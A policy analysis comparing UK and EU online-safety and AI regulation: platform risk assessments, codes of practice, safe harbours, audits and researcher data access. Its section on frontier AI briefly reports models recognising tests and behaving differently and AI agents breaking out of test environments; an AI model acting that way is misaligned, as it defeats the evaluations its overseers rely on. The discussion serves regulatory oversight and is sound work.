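Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) tells companies to improve in five areas: covering every kind of harm, analysing their features properly, showing that their controls work, using relevant evidence and making someone responsible for the process. The *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) from the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, highlights Ofcom's observations that two-thirds of the platforms named no one responsible for ensuring the assessment was sound, and that one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm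 it analysed. *What can we learn*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, reports that Ofcom now expects companies to explain and support any rating of "low" or "negligible". Because companies benefit from low ratings, this was probably the most useful correction Ofcom could make.

Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised risk assessments or further information, according to Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026). Snapchat "materially" improved its illegal content assessment after Ofcom's enforcement team stepped in, and as a result must now adopt a broad range of safety measures. Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* describes how the provider of Pixeldrain, a file-sharing service, also reassessed the risk after discussions with Ofcom and began matching uploads against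 known images of child sexual abuse.

In both cases a more honest rating led to concrete protection, which is the system's purpose. But both companies revised their ratings under pressure from Ofcom, which can't apply that pressure to all of the many thousands of services it oversees. For the second year it demanded assessments from 30 providers, covering 43 services, by 31 July 2026.

### Meta's scam advertisements

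On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertising. Meta can inspect the file and reply before the Commission makes a decision. The case is the clearest example so far of a company that identified a risk year after year without, in the Commission's view, dealing with it.

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements were viewed billions of times in the EU. A typical ad shows an AI-generated or altered video of a public figure who appears to have made money from an investment. People who click on it are taken to a fraudulent page and asked for their payment details.

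The Commission thinks Meta did not properly assess how severe and probable the risk was under Article 34, or study the tactics that scammers use repeatedly. It also thinks Meta's measures under Article 35 were inadequate. Meta allegedly failed to adopt or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. The risk "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual assessments.

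Meta was aware of the risk of scams. Bernard (2024) noted in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* that Meta had added its own category, "deceptive and misleading", to the risks it drew from the DSA. If the Commission is right, Meta still did not learn enough from that category.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. In a statement carried by ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), it said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, and that it already verifies advertisers. The removal counts do not answer the complaint, because a high count could mean either that Meta catches nearly all scam advertisements or that scammers post a great many. Telling which would require knowing how many scam advertisements people still saw and whether that number was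 falling.

Meta can reasonably argue that an unchanged rating alone does not prove neglect, because scammers adapt and a risk can stay at the same level while a company works harder every year to contain it. The Commission's case depends on the claim that Meta did not adjust its methods. Its evidence for this came from outside the annual reports and included internal responses, answers to its information requests and complaints from regulators in Ireland, Austria and the Czech Republic.

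### TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the danger of "rabbit holes" in its "For You" feed, meaning long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The more a user watches one kind of video, the more of it the feed shows. In February, the Commission had issued provisional findings about other features of the app, such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

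Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said the team had not needed the exact algorithm. Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. A single clip about what someone eats in a day is harmless, but the alleged damage comes from seeing hundreds of them. The officials concluded that TikTok's tools for breaking this pattern do not work. For example, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button loses its effect after a while.

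According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok's 2025 risk assessment acknowledged that repeated viewing of "concentrated content" could harm well-being even when each video was within its rules. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to all "online engagement risks", a category that also included dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. It rated their severity "medium-high", their probability "likely", and the residual risk after safeguards "medium".

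The main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos. TikTok does not say in its report how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence for the "medium" rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up, so, as Isola points out, the removals do not show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

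TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report about an internal review, according to which TikTok had kept a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. A company can measure what such a safeguard achieves by comparing users with and without it. Requiring companies to disclose the results of relevant experiments would probably improve these reports more than adding many pages of description.

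Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which is understandable but makes the dispute hard for outsiders to judge.

### Instagram Instants

Ofcom's investigation of Instagram Instants concerns what a company must do before it launches something new, whereas the Meta and TikTok findings concern services that had been running for years. Meta introduced Instants, which lets people share photos that disappear after being viewed, in May 2026. On 6 October, Ofcom began examining whether, before the launch, Meta had carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content and the risks to children. This is Ofcom's first investigation of Meta under the Act (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens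 first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). Ofcom has not made even a provisional finding.

Meta maintains that it did the risk assessment and informed Ofcom before the launch, according to Loupia (2026) in *Instagram : le Royaume-Uni enquête sur les risques de la fonction Instants*. Meta also points to built-in safeguards, and the Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks* lists blocks on screenshots, resharing and forwarding.

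If Meta's account is correct, the dispute is about the quality of its risk assessment. The safeguards are relevant but do not settle the dispute, because a safeguard can create its own risk. Blocking screenshots makes it harder to pass a teenager's photo around a school, but it could also leave a teenager who receives a threatening image with nothing to show a parent or the police. A good assessment would consider both effects before launch. The regulator's check can also come late, as Ofcom opened its investigation about five months after the feature reached users.

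### Does repetition improve the assessments?

Evidence from the DSA is discouraging for supporters of annual assessment who hope that companies will get better with practice. ECNL found that the second and third rounds were better organised and easier to read but saw no meaningful improvement in content. Liberties and EPD found no substantive progress between the two published rounds. In Isola's comparison, TikTok's list of systemic risks grew from ten in 2023 to twelve in 2025, and in 2024 TikTok added online well-being and a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors. Its measures against compulsive use stayed largely the same between 2024 and 2025, apart from new specialist teams.

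The companies improved their assessments mostly when a regulator objected to something specific. TikTok added its well-being category a few months after the Commission opened proceedings over addictive design, though TikTok did not link the two. Snapchat and Pixeldrain revised their assessments after Ofcom challenged them.

This comparison is not controlled, because Ofcom chose which companies to press, and Ofcom is also reporting on its own success. A better document does not guarantee a safer service either. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a company that hears nothing back about its report has little reason to change more than the headings. The Board's refusal to set expectations may also have encouraged companies to think that tidier reports would be enough. Ofcom's second-year records offer a fairer test because it promised the services it supervises individual feedback on their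 first records.

### Safety frameworks and model reports

Frontier developers divide the same work between two documents. A safety framework is a company's general policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what results would trigger stronger safeguards, and who decides. A model report applies that policy to a particular model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published frameworks before any law required them.

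For companies that sign the AI Act's code of practice, both documents are part of compliance. The developer identifies a model's systemic risks, tests the model's capabilities and works out how they could lead to harm. It then estimates the probability and severity of that harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable. In its model report, the developer must justify the decision, state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and include random samples of inputs and outputs from the relevant tests.

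California's SB 53 requires large developers to release a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk with each new frontier model, in addition to the published framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

| | When the company must assess | How it rates the risk | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Every year, and before launching critical features | By severity and probability, on its own scale | The Commission and the national coordinator; later the public, with redactions |
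| OSA | Reviewed at least yearly, and before significant changes | High, medium, low or negligible for each harm | Ofcom on request |
| AI Act code | During development and before release, with later updates | By probability and severity, against risk tiers the developer defines | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where the risks call for it |
| SB 53 | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Against capability thresholds the developer defines | The public, with redactions; the state receives summaries on internal use |

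The frontier rules repeat the DSA's main weakness by letting developers set their own thresholds. The code calls for measurable tiers but leaves companies to decide where each begins and how much risk to accept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used different names and definitions for their levels, so "high" at one company may not match any level at another. Companies can also change their thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Publishing the framework at least lets readers see such a change, whereas TikTok's report refers to a variable "risk tolerance" without showing readers how it changes.

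SB 53 defines harm more precisely than the DSA. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This gives developers the kind of benchmark CERRE found missing from platform law. However, the statute sets no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident, and nobody can reliably calculate how likely one is.

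The lack of common metrics is easier to remedy for models than for platforms. An outside team can put the same questions to every company's model and compare the scores, whereas no comparable test exists for a social network's effect on elections. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and its partners tested models this way in 2025 with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. A developer that rated its model "low" for biological risk after such a result would need to justify that rating.

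Regulators can also test platforms directly, as the Commission did with TikTok. But the Commission took two and a half years to develop its investigative tools, and it used them on a feed that millions of people were already watching. Testers can often start testing AI models before release, and they can repeat the tests on the next model.

These tests measure capability, which is only part of risk. The risk from a model with a high virology score also depends on how many people would try to misuse it, whether its safeguards would stop them and whether they could do the physical work. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons assistance, although it had not established that the model had done so. Anthropic acted cautiously on uncertain evidence, but it was free to choose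 a less cautious response.

Tests give the least reassurance about loss of control, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Models can sometimes recognise a test, as Anthropic reported of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and may behave differently when they do. An agent may also cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable, much as TikTok's feed can through videos that are harmless individually. METR, an outside evaluation group, judged in October 2026 that Anthropic's own risk report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

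Developers release models more often than platforms publish their annual risk assessments, so they will get plenty of practice at writing them. The platforms' record suggests that practice will improve the layout of the assessments sooner than their substance, unless the AI Office responds to individual reports. The Office could start by asking each developer to state, before testing begins, what result would stop a release.

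## Codes of practice and what following them protects

After a company rates its risks, it must decide which safeguards are enough. Under the OSA, companies can largely rely on Ofcom's codes of practice for this decision, because following them counts as compliance. The EU gives weaker legal protection to companies that follow its codes, both for platforms and for frontier AI. The stronger the legal protection, the more it matters whether the code contains the right measures.

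### How Ofcom makes a code

Ofcom begins with evidence of how a harm happens and which precautions reduce it, then drafts specific measures and consults on them. The part of the Act that governs the codes, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, requires Ofcom to consult a range of people, including the Secretary of State, the Information Commissioner, the Children's Commissioner, and representatives of companies, users, children and victims. For codes on illegal content, Ofcom must also consult experts in law enforcement and national security.

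The measures in Ofcom's codes must be proportionate, technically feasible and detailed enough for companies to know what to do. *Our approach to developing Codes measures* describes how Ofcom applied these tests to the first edition. It aimed the most demanding measures at the riskiest services, and applied the measures on grooming and child abuse images even to small services if the risk was high. It dropped some measures for small, low-risk services after respondents persuaded it that they were disproportionate. Ofcom deferred suggestions that needed more evidence to a second consultation, which it promised for spring 2025.

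Ofcom sends the finished draft to the Secretary of State, who then lays it before Parliament. The minister can order changes only on limited grounds, such as national security or public safety, and cannot require a particular measure. Either House can reject the draft within 40 days, not counting long recesses, but neither can amend it. If neither House objects, Ofcom must issue the code, which takes effect 21 days later. Ofcom can skip consultation and Parliament only for minor amendments, and only if the minister agrees.

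Most of the Online Safety Act's safety duties take effect only when the first code of practice on them comes into force. A delay in issuing the code therefore delays the duty itself, as has happened with the extra duties on the largest services.

### What the safe harbour covers

Section 49 of the Online Safety Act contains the safe harbour. A provider "is to be treated as complying with a relevant duty" if it takes the measures that a code recommends for that duty. It only needs to take the measures relevant to its own service.

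Companies may choose measures other than those in a code, but they must then record how those measures meet the duty and pay particular regard to users' privacy and freedom of expression. Departing from a code does not in itself make a company liable, but Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant. Only companies that depart from a code have to persuade Ofcom that their measures work.

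This protection covers only the duties listed in section 49, which do not include the duty to carry out a proper risk assessment. Meta could follow every measure in the codes and still lose the Instagram Instants case if its assessment before the launch was inadequate. If the protection also covered the risk assessment duty, a company could escape many measures by rating its own risk as low.

### Fifteen months for one measure

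Ofcom's recent measure on intimate images shows how long the process takes when the harm is familiar and a remedy already exists. The remedy is hash matching, which turns an image into a number and compares it with the numbers of images already known to be illegal. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds images of child sexual abuse, explained the technique to a House of Lords inquiry (Communications and Digital Committee, *Online Safety Act*, 2025). It works the same way whatever the images show, and "perceptual" versions can also catch near-duplicates.

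Some companies were already using hash matching to detect intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The charity SWGfL runs a database of these hashes, StopNCII.org. People can create a hash, a numerical fingerprint of a picture, on their own device and submit it without handing over the picture.

- 30 June 2025: Ofcom proposes the measure in a wider consultation, *Online Safety* (2025).
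- 18 February 2026: Ofcom says it will fast-track its decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications accelerates timeline for proactive technology requirement* (2026).
- 18 May 2026: Ofcom confirms the measure in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026).
- 1 June 2026: the minister, Kanishka Narayan, lays the amended codes before Parliament, as Hansard (2026) records.
- 9 September 2026: Ofcom (2026) warns companies that they have only weeks left, and opens an enforcement programme.
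- 30 September 2026: the measure comes into force.

The process took 457 days, or 15 months. Ofcom spent 322 of those days consulting and deciding. The draft then took 14 days to reach Parliament, and another 100 days passed before Ofcom's September warning. The 21-day rule implies that Ofcom issued the amended codes on the same day as the warning. Parliament's stage was slow, but Ofcom's consultation and analysis took more than twice as long.

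Ofcom hurried this process, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) attributes to strong interest from government, Parliament and others, including a public promise by the Prime Minister in February. Further measures reached Parliament only on 16 November 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) says they extend hash matching to child abuse images on pornography sites and to terrorist material on other platforms. Given the 40-day and 21-day periods, they cannot take effect before mid-January 2027.

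The consultation improved the measure. About 50 respondents commented on it, and some pointed out that a database may contain fingerprints of images that nobody has checked, so a platform could block a lawful picture. Ofcom responded partly by drafting guidance on how much of the detected material human moderators should review.

Ofcom also had to decide which services to include. One threshold in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) is 700,000 UK users. When Ofcom proposed that figure for hash matching, Sexton called it "rather arbitrary" because a site with 600,000 users could be left out. But he thought an imperfect threshold that Ofcom could test and adjust was better than further delay. According to the government's memorandum, some smaller high-risk services, such as file-sharing sites, are also covered.

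Companies can technically still use another method, but in September Ofcom warned those without hash matching that they must prove their systems work equally well. By 26 October it had contacted 25 high-risk services, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked UK users instead. Ofcom had also opened investigations into two pornography providers. A specific measure with a set date can evidently change what companies do within weeks, although some responded by leaving the UK.

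### A minimum that becomes a maximum

The main criticism of the safe harbour is that it encourages companies to do only what Ofcom lists. Baroness Kidron, founder of the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, made this criticism to the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2025. A company that replaces Ofcom's measure with a quicker or better one of its own loses its guaranteed protection. Ofcom therefore "always has to be right", and the codes preserve the best practice of the year it drafted them.

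Viscount Colville, a member of the committee, asked Kidron what the problem was, since a company that adds to Ofcom's measures keeps its protection. He was right about that, but her objection is strongest where a company wants to replace a listed measure with something better. Companies made the same complaint during Ofcom's first consultation. Airbnb argued that a prescriptive code could lead firms to adopt the listed measure without considering a more effective one, and Meta asked Ofcom to offer more than one route to the safe harbour for each measure.

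At the same hearing, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC said that a company has no obligation to act when its own risk assessment identifies a harm that no code addresses. Yet a large platform may be the first to notice a new danger because it has the data. In its consultation response, the Online Safety Act Network, a group that follows the Act's implementation, had proposed a general measure requiring companies to address every risk they identify.

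The Lords returned to this dispute on 30 October 2025 through a regret motion, which lets peers record dissatisfaction with a measure without blocking it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued that the children's codes act as "a ceiling, not a floor", according to Hansard's *Motion to Regret*. Colville, now more critical, worried that nothing stops a company from withdrawing protections that go beyond the codes. Clement-Jones withdrew the motion after the minister replied.

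Some of this is prediction, since the peers reasoned from incentives and did not name a company that had dropped a protection because the codes left it out. Colville mentioned that the app LiveMe had gone further than the codes by banning children from livestreaming. Companies also have reasons to exceed the minimum, such as their reputation with parents and advertisers.

The criticism about evidence is better supported. Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, told the committee that Ofcom demands a lot of proof before it recommends a measure, presumably to protect itself against legal challenges from the industry. He gave the example of "com groups", online networks that groom children and coerce them into harming themselves. Burrows had warned Ofcom about them in January 2024, and law enforcement agencies had since issued six advisories. Twenty months after his warning, he could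 see no sign that Ofcom had written the codes with these groups in mind. Kidron pointed out that the companies hold much of the evidence Ofcom wants.

### Ofcom's defence

Ofcom's main defence is that the Act gives it little choice. The Act itself creates the safe harbour and requires measures to be clear and detailed. Ofcom must also consider proportionality, so it cannot impose an expensive system on a small forum merely because the system might help. To address the gaps, it publishes the measures it can already justify and adds more later, an approach it calls "banking what we already have".

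Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered the regret motion, defended legal certainty more directly. She said that companies, users and Ofcom would find it harder to know what the law required if Ofcom stopped setting out in advance how far companies must go. More court challenges might follow, which would also delay protection. She described the codes as "the foundation, not the limit".

Ofcom has kept its promise to revise the codes. Besides the additions on intimate images and child abuse, it published *Crisis response protocol* (2026) in June, and it plans to consult by the end of the year on a new legal requirement to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. It has also acted on incomplete evidence. The government admits in its memorandum that there is "a lack of robust quantitative evidence" on the effects of the intimate image measure, but Ofcom went ahead because it knew the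 abuse was common and had good reason to think hash matching worked.

These replies justify a safe harbour, but they do not answer Govender. A company could remain certain about the listed measures and still have to respond to a serious risk it has found itself. The obstacle is the Act's requirement for detail. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint Civil Society Briefing Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025) quotes the rule that measures must be "sufficiently clear" for providers to understand what they entail. A duty to deal with whatever risks a company finds is hard to reconcile with that rule, because the company could not tell when it had done enough. Parliament may have to change the Act if it wants both clear measures and a duty of this kind.

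### The DSA's voluntary codes and guidelines

The DSA offers companies much less certainty. Under Article 45, the Commission encourages platforms to draw up voluntary codes of conduct. It brought a code on illegal hate speech into the DSA framework in January 2025 and one on disinformation the following month. Both had begun as voluntary agreements before the DSA.

Under a recital of the DSA, taking part in a code does not in itself establish compliance, but refusing the Commission's invitation to join one without a proper explanation may count against a company. Auditors also check whether very large services keep their commitments under these codes. Even so, a company can leave a code, as X left the disinformation code in 2023, or decline individual commitments. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add the fact-checking envisaged by that code to its search results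 or YouTube.

The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published on 14 July 2025, are closer to an Ofcom code. They explain how platforms can meet the DSA's duty to protect minors. The recommendations include private accounts by default, safer recommender systems, controls for blocking other users, and age checks for the riskiest content. The Commission uses the guidelines as a benchmark when it judges compliance, but adopting every recommendation does not guarantee that a platform has complied.

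Companies dislike this uncertainty, but it lets the Commission act on problems it has not yet written rules for. It opened its case against TikTok in February 2024, partly over "rabbit holes", almost a year and a half before it published the guidelines. However, companies may learn what the law requires only from an enforcement case, which can take years.

### Who wrote and signed the EU's AI code

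The AI Act gives developers broad duties and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The AI Office organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and thirteen independent experts led it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the safety groups. About a thousand people took part, including developers, academics, campaigners and rights holders. The main developers had their own workshops with the drafters, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access.

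Work on the code began on 30 September 2024. After three public drafts, the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May. On 1 August, one day before the duties began, the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed that the code was adequate. Unlike most OSA duties, the AI Act's duties did not depend on the code to take effect.

Drafting the whole AI code took less time than Ofcom needed for one measure on intimate images. The AI code had no parliamentary stage to go through, but it also left more undecided. Ofcom had to specify which services should use hash matching and how good their databases should be, while the AI code leaves developers to set their own risk tiers.

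The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models broadly. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter's ten commitments include writing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents.

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter and objected in particular to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

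Updating the code should be simpler than amending one of Ofcom's, because the AI Act does not require a parliamentary vote. The AI Office is responsible for encouraging and facilitating revisions. When the code appeared, the Commission planned to review it at least every two years, so the first review would be due by mid-2027. Two years is a long time in frontier AI, since the break-ins by AI agents during testing came to light within about a year of the code's publication.

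### What signing the AI code is worth

The text of the Act does not support the claim by some commentators that the AI code is a safe harbour, or the claim by others that signing it brings a "presumption of conformity".

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act both allow a developer to rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" with its duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer gains a presumption of conformity only by following such a standard, and only for the duties the standard covers. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance".

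A signatory can cite the code as its method of complying, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law. Under the code's statement of objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Section 49 of the OSA gives companies far stronger protection, because Ofcom must treat a company that takes the recommended measures as compliant.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What a company gains by following it |
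|---|---|---|
| OSA code of practice | Ofcom, subject to the minister and Parliament | Ofcom must treat it as complying with the duties covered |
| DSA code of conduct | Platforms and other participants, with the Commission's encouragement | Some evidence of good practice, but no presumption |
| DSA guidelines on minors | The Commission | A benchmark for compliance, but no guarantee |
| AI Act code of practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office organising | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, open to challenge |
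| AI Act harmonised standard | European standards bodies | A presumption of conformity for the duties covered |

Signing still has practical advantages. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories were following the code, while companies that had not signed could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission also promised to be patient with signatories that acted in good faith but had not yet implemented everything during the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026.

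xAI signed only part of the code, so it can rely on the code for its safety duties under Article 55 but needs another way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties under Article 53. Meta, which rejected the code, needs its own method for every duty that applies to it. The Commission expects developers that have not signed the code to explain their approach, for example by comparing their measures with the code's. The code could therefore become the standard for judging even companies that rejected it, much as Ofcom uses hash matching to judge the alternatives.

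### Writing measures for harms that have not happened

Ofcom's method for drafting codes depends on evidence that a harm is occurring and that a precaution reduces it at a reasonable cost. Ofcom had most of this evidence for intimate images and still took 15 months. No regulator can collect the same evidence about an AI-assisted pandemic before one happens, and a regulator that waited for it would have failed to prevent the pandemic. Evidence-led drafting cannot work for the worst frontier risks if the evidence must come from past harm.

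Other kinds of evidence can take its place. Evaluators can run capability tests, such as the virology questions, and hire experts to try to get past a model's safeguards. A drafter can then base a measure on what the model can do and how well the safeguards resist attack, without estimating how often disasters occur. Near misses are also useful evidence. The incidents of 2026 showed that an agent can get out of a badly configured test, so a measure on isolating test environments could be as specific as Ofcom's measure on hash matching.

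This approach suits biological and cyber misuse better than loss of control. Misuse safeguards face human attackers, whom testers can imitate reasonably well, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Drafters can still require procedures such as monitoring a company's internal agents, but they have much less basis for promising that these procedures are enough.

Proportionality would also be a problem for an Ofcom-style regulator. If nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, a company can always argue that an expensive precaution is excessive. The EU has reduced this problem by making the detailed commitments voluntary, but this also let Meta stay out. A binding code would need a statute letting the regulator act on a credible risk of very severe harm, even when its probability is unknown.

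The strength of the legal protection should probably depend on how much the drafters know. A full safe harbour is reasonable for a measure that people can specify and check, such as a security standard for storing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It is much riskier for a general judgement that a model is safe, because a company would keep its protection even after new evidence showed that the measures were inadequate. For such judgements, the AI Act's weaker formula is better, even though a developer that keeps every commitment in the code may still have to defend itself.

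That formula works only if somebody updates the code when the evidence changes. Ofcom's experience suggests setting up an urgent procedure in advance, since its quick route covers only minor amendments and its fast track still took months. After a serious incident, the AI Office could, for example, issue a temporary measure that lapses after a year unless a full consultation supports it.

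## Audits, researcher access and publication

A company writes its own risk assessment and decides, at least at first, whether it has followed a code. The DSA lets outsiders check the company's conclusions through yearly audits, data access for researchers and published reports. The OSA requires no yearly audit and leaves most of the checking to Ofcom.

### Who audits the very large services

Article 37 of the DSA requires each very large service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The company chooses the auditor, which checks compliance with duties ranging from complaints handling to risk assessment. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises, answer questions and not influence the result.

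An auditor cannot sell the company other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. Large accounting and consulting firms have done most of the audits. In the first round, EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. The Wikimedia Foundation hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm.

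The Commission's delegated regulation on audits, adopted in October 2023, requires "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If any conclusion is negative, the overall opinion must be negative too. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes and a timetable. The company then has a month to set out what it will do or justify not acting.

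### What the audits concluded

The companies published the first audit reports in November 2024. Negative overall opinions were common, even for services that had met most of their duties. Under the scoring rule, a service with a few fields missing from its advertising archive gets the same overall result as one that neglected its risk assessment, so readers have to check the findings on each duty to judge how well a service complied.

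The audit reports are most useful on duties that an auditor can test directly, such as giving users reasons when a platform removes their posts. They are weakest on systemic risk, because nobody has set a standard for a good risk assessment. Under the delegated regulation, the company supplies the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor that doubts a benchmark can comment on it but has no official benchmark to use instead. Much of the audit therefore tests whether the company met its own benchmarks.

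Some auditors also withheld a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An accounting firm has good reason not to contradict a regulator during a case, but the audit can then lack a conclusion on the most disputed parts of a service.

Critics of the system usually begin with auditors' financial incentives. A firm that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and the ban on other services covers only work related to the audit, so a large firm can still sell the same client tax advice. The negative opinions show that auditors did not approve everything, but a negative finding on a technical duty does the client little damage, while a finding that its main product harms teenagers could do a great deal.

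Auditors' independence is probably a smaller problem than the lack of an agreed measure of systemic risk, which would hamper even a fully independent auditor. Meta's Facebook and Instagram went through annual audits during much of the period in which, according to the Commission, the risk from scam advertisements hardly changed. The Commission had to build its case from evidence other than the audits.

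Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT's search function will come under the same audit rules in January 2027. The first very large services published their audits 15 months after their duties began. On that timetable, OpenAI would publish ChatGPT's first audit in about April 2028, and by then it will probably have replaced the models the auditor examined.

### Data for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers study a very large service without relying on the company's own reports. Vetted researchers can request data that the company does not make public, such as records of what its algorithm recommended. To be vetted, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge whether the company's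 safeguards are adequate.

The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. It works as follows:

1. The researcher applies to a national Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the company's home country makes the final decision, so many applications end up in Ireland.
2. That coordinator has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide whether to send the company a formal request.
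3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
4. The coordinator rules on the objection within another 15 days.

A researcher whose request is contested can therefore wait almost five months for data, even if everyone meets the deadlines. That delay is tolerable for a study of how a feed affects teenagers over several years, but too long for tracking disinformation during an election campaign.

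AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is an early user of the route. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe its investigation into whether Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above the search results, reduce visits to news sites and so threaten media pluralism. Questions of this kind are the best argument for vetted access, because outsiders can collect the answers themselves but only Google knows how many people read one and then clicked on a source.

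The other route covers data that anyone can already see on a service, such as public posts and their view counts. Researchers at non-profit groups can use it without belonging to a university. The company must provide the data "without undue delay", in real time where that is technically possible, but the DSA sets no fixed deadline. Each company handles its own applications, which gives it considerable power to slow down its critics.

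In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request data and often left them with partial or unreliable data. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in conflict with EU privacy law. The Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, had taken X to court in Berlin over data on Germany's February 2025 election. It won an interim order that month, but the litigation continued after the campaign it wanted to study had ended.

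Public-data access will probably reveal less about ChatGPT than about a social network. Researchers can watch a false story spread on X because the posts are public, but normally only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Vetted access could reveal more, such as which sites the search function cites, how often people click on them and how the answers vary between languages. OpenAI must also publish an archive of the advertisements it shows in the EU, where it began showing them only weeks before the designation.

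The OSA did not originally give researchers a right to data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create one and decide its details through regulations.

### Edited reports in the EU, private records in the UK

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires very large services to publish their risk assessments, audit reports and responses to the auditors. A company may cut material that would reveal confidential information, weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. It must give its reasons for the cuts to the Commission and its national coordinator, so both know what is missing.

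The UK's Online Safety Act does not generally require services to publish their risk assessments. Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, pointed this out when the Act was still a Bill before Parliament. According to Ofcom, even categorised services need to publish only a summary. The company writes the summary, so it can leave out the weak evidence that an outside expert would most want to see.

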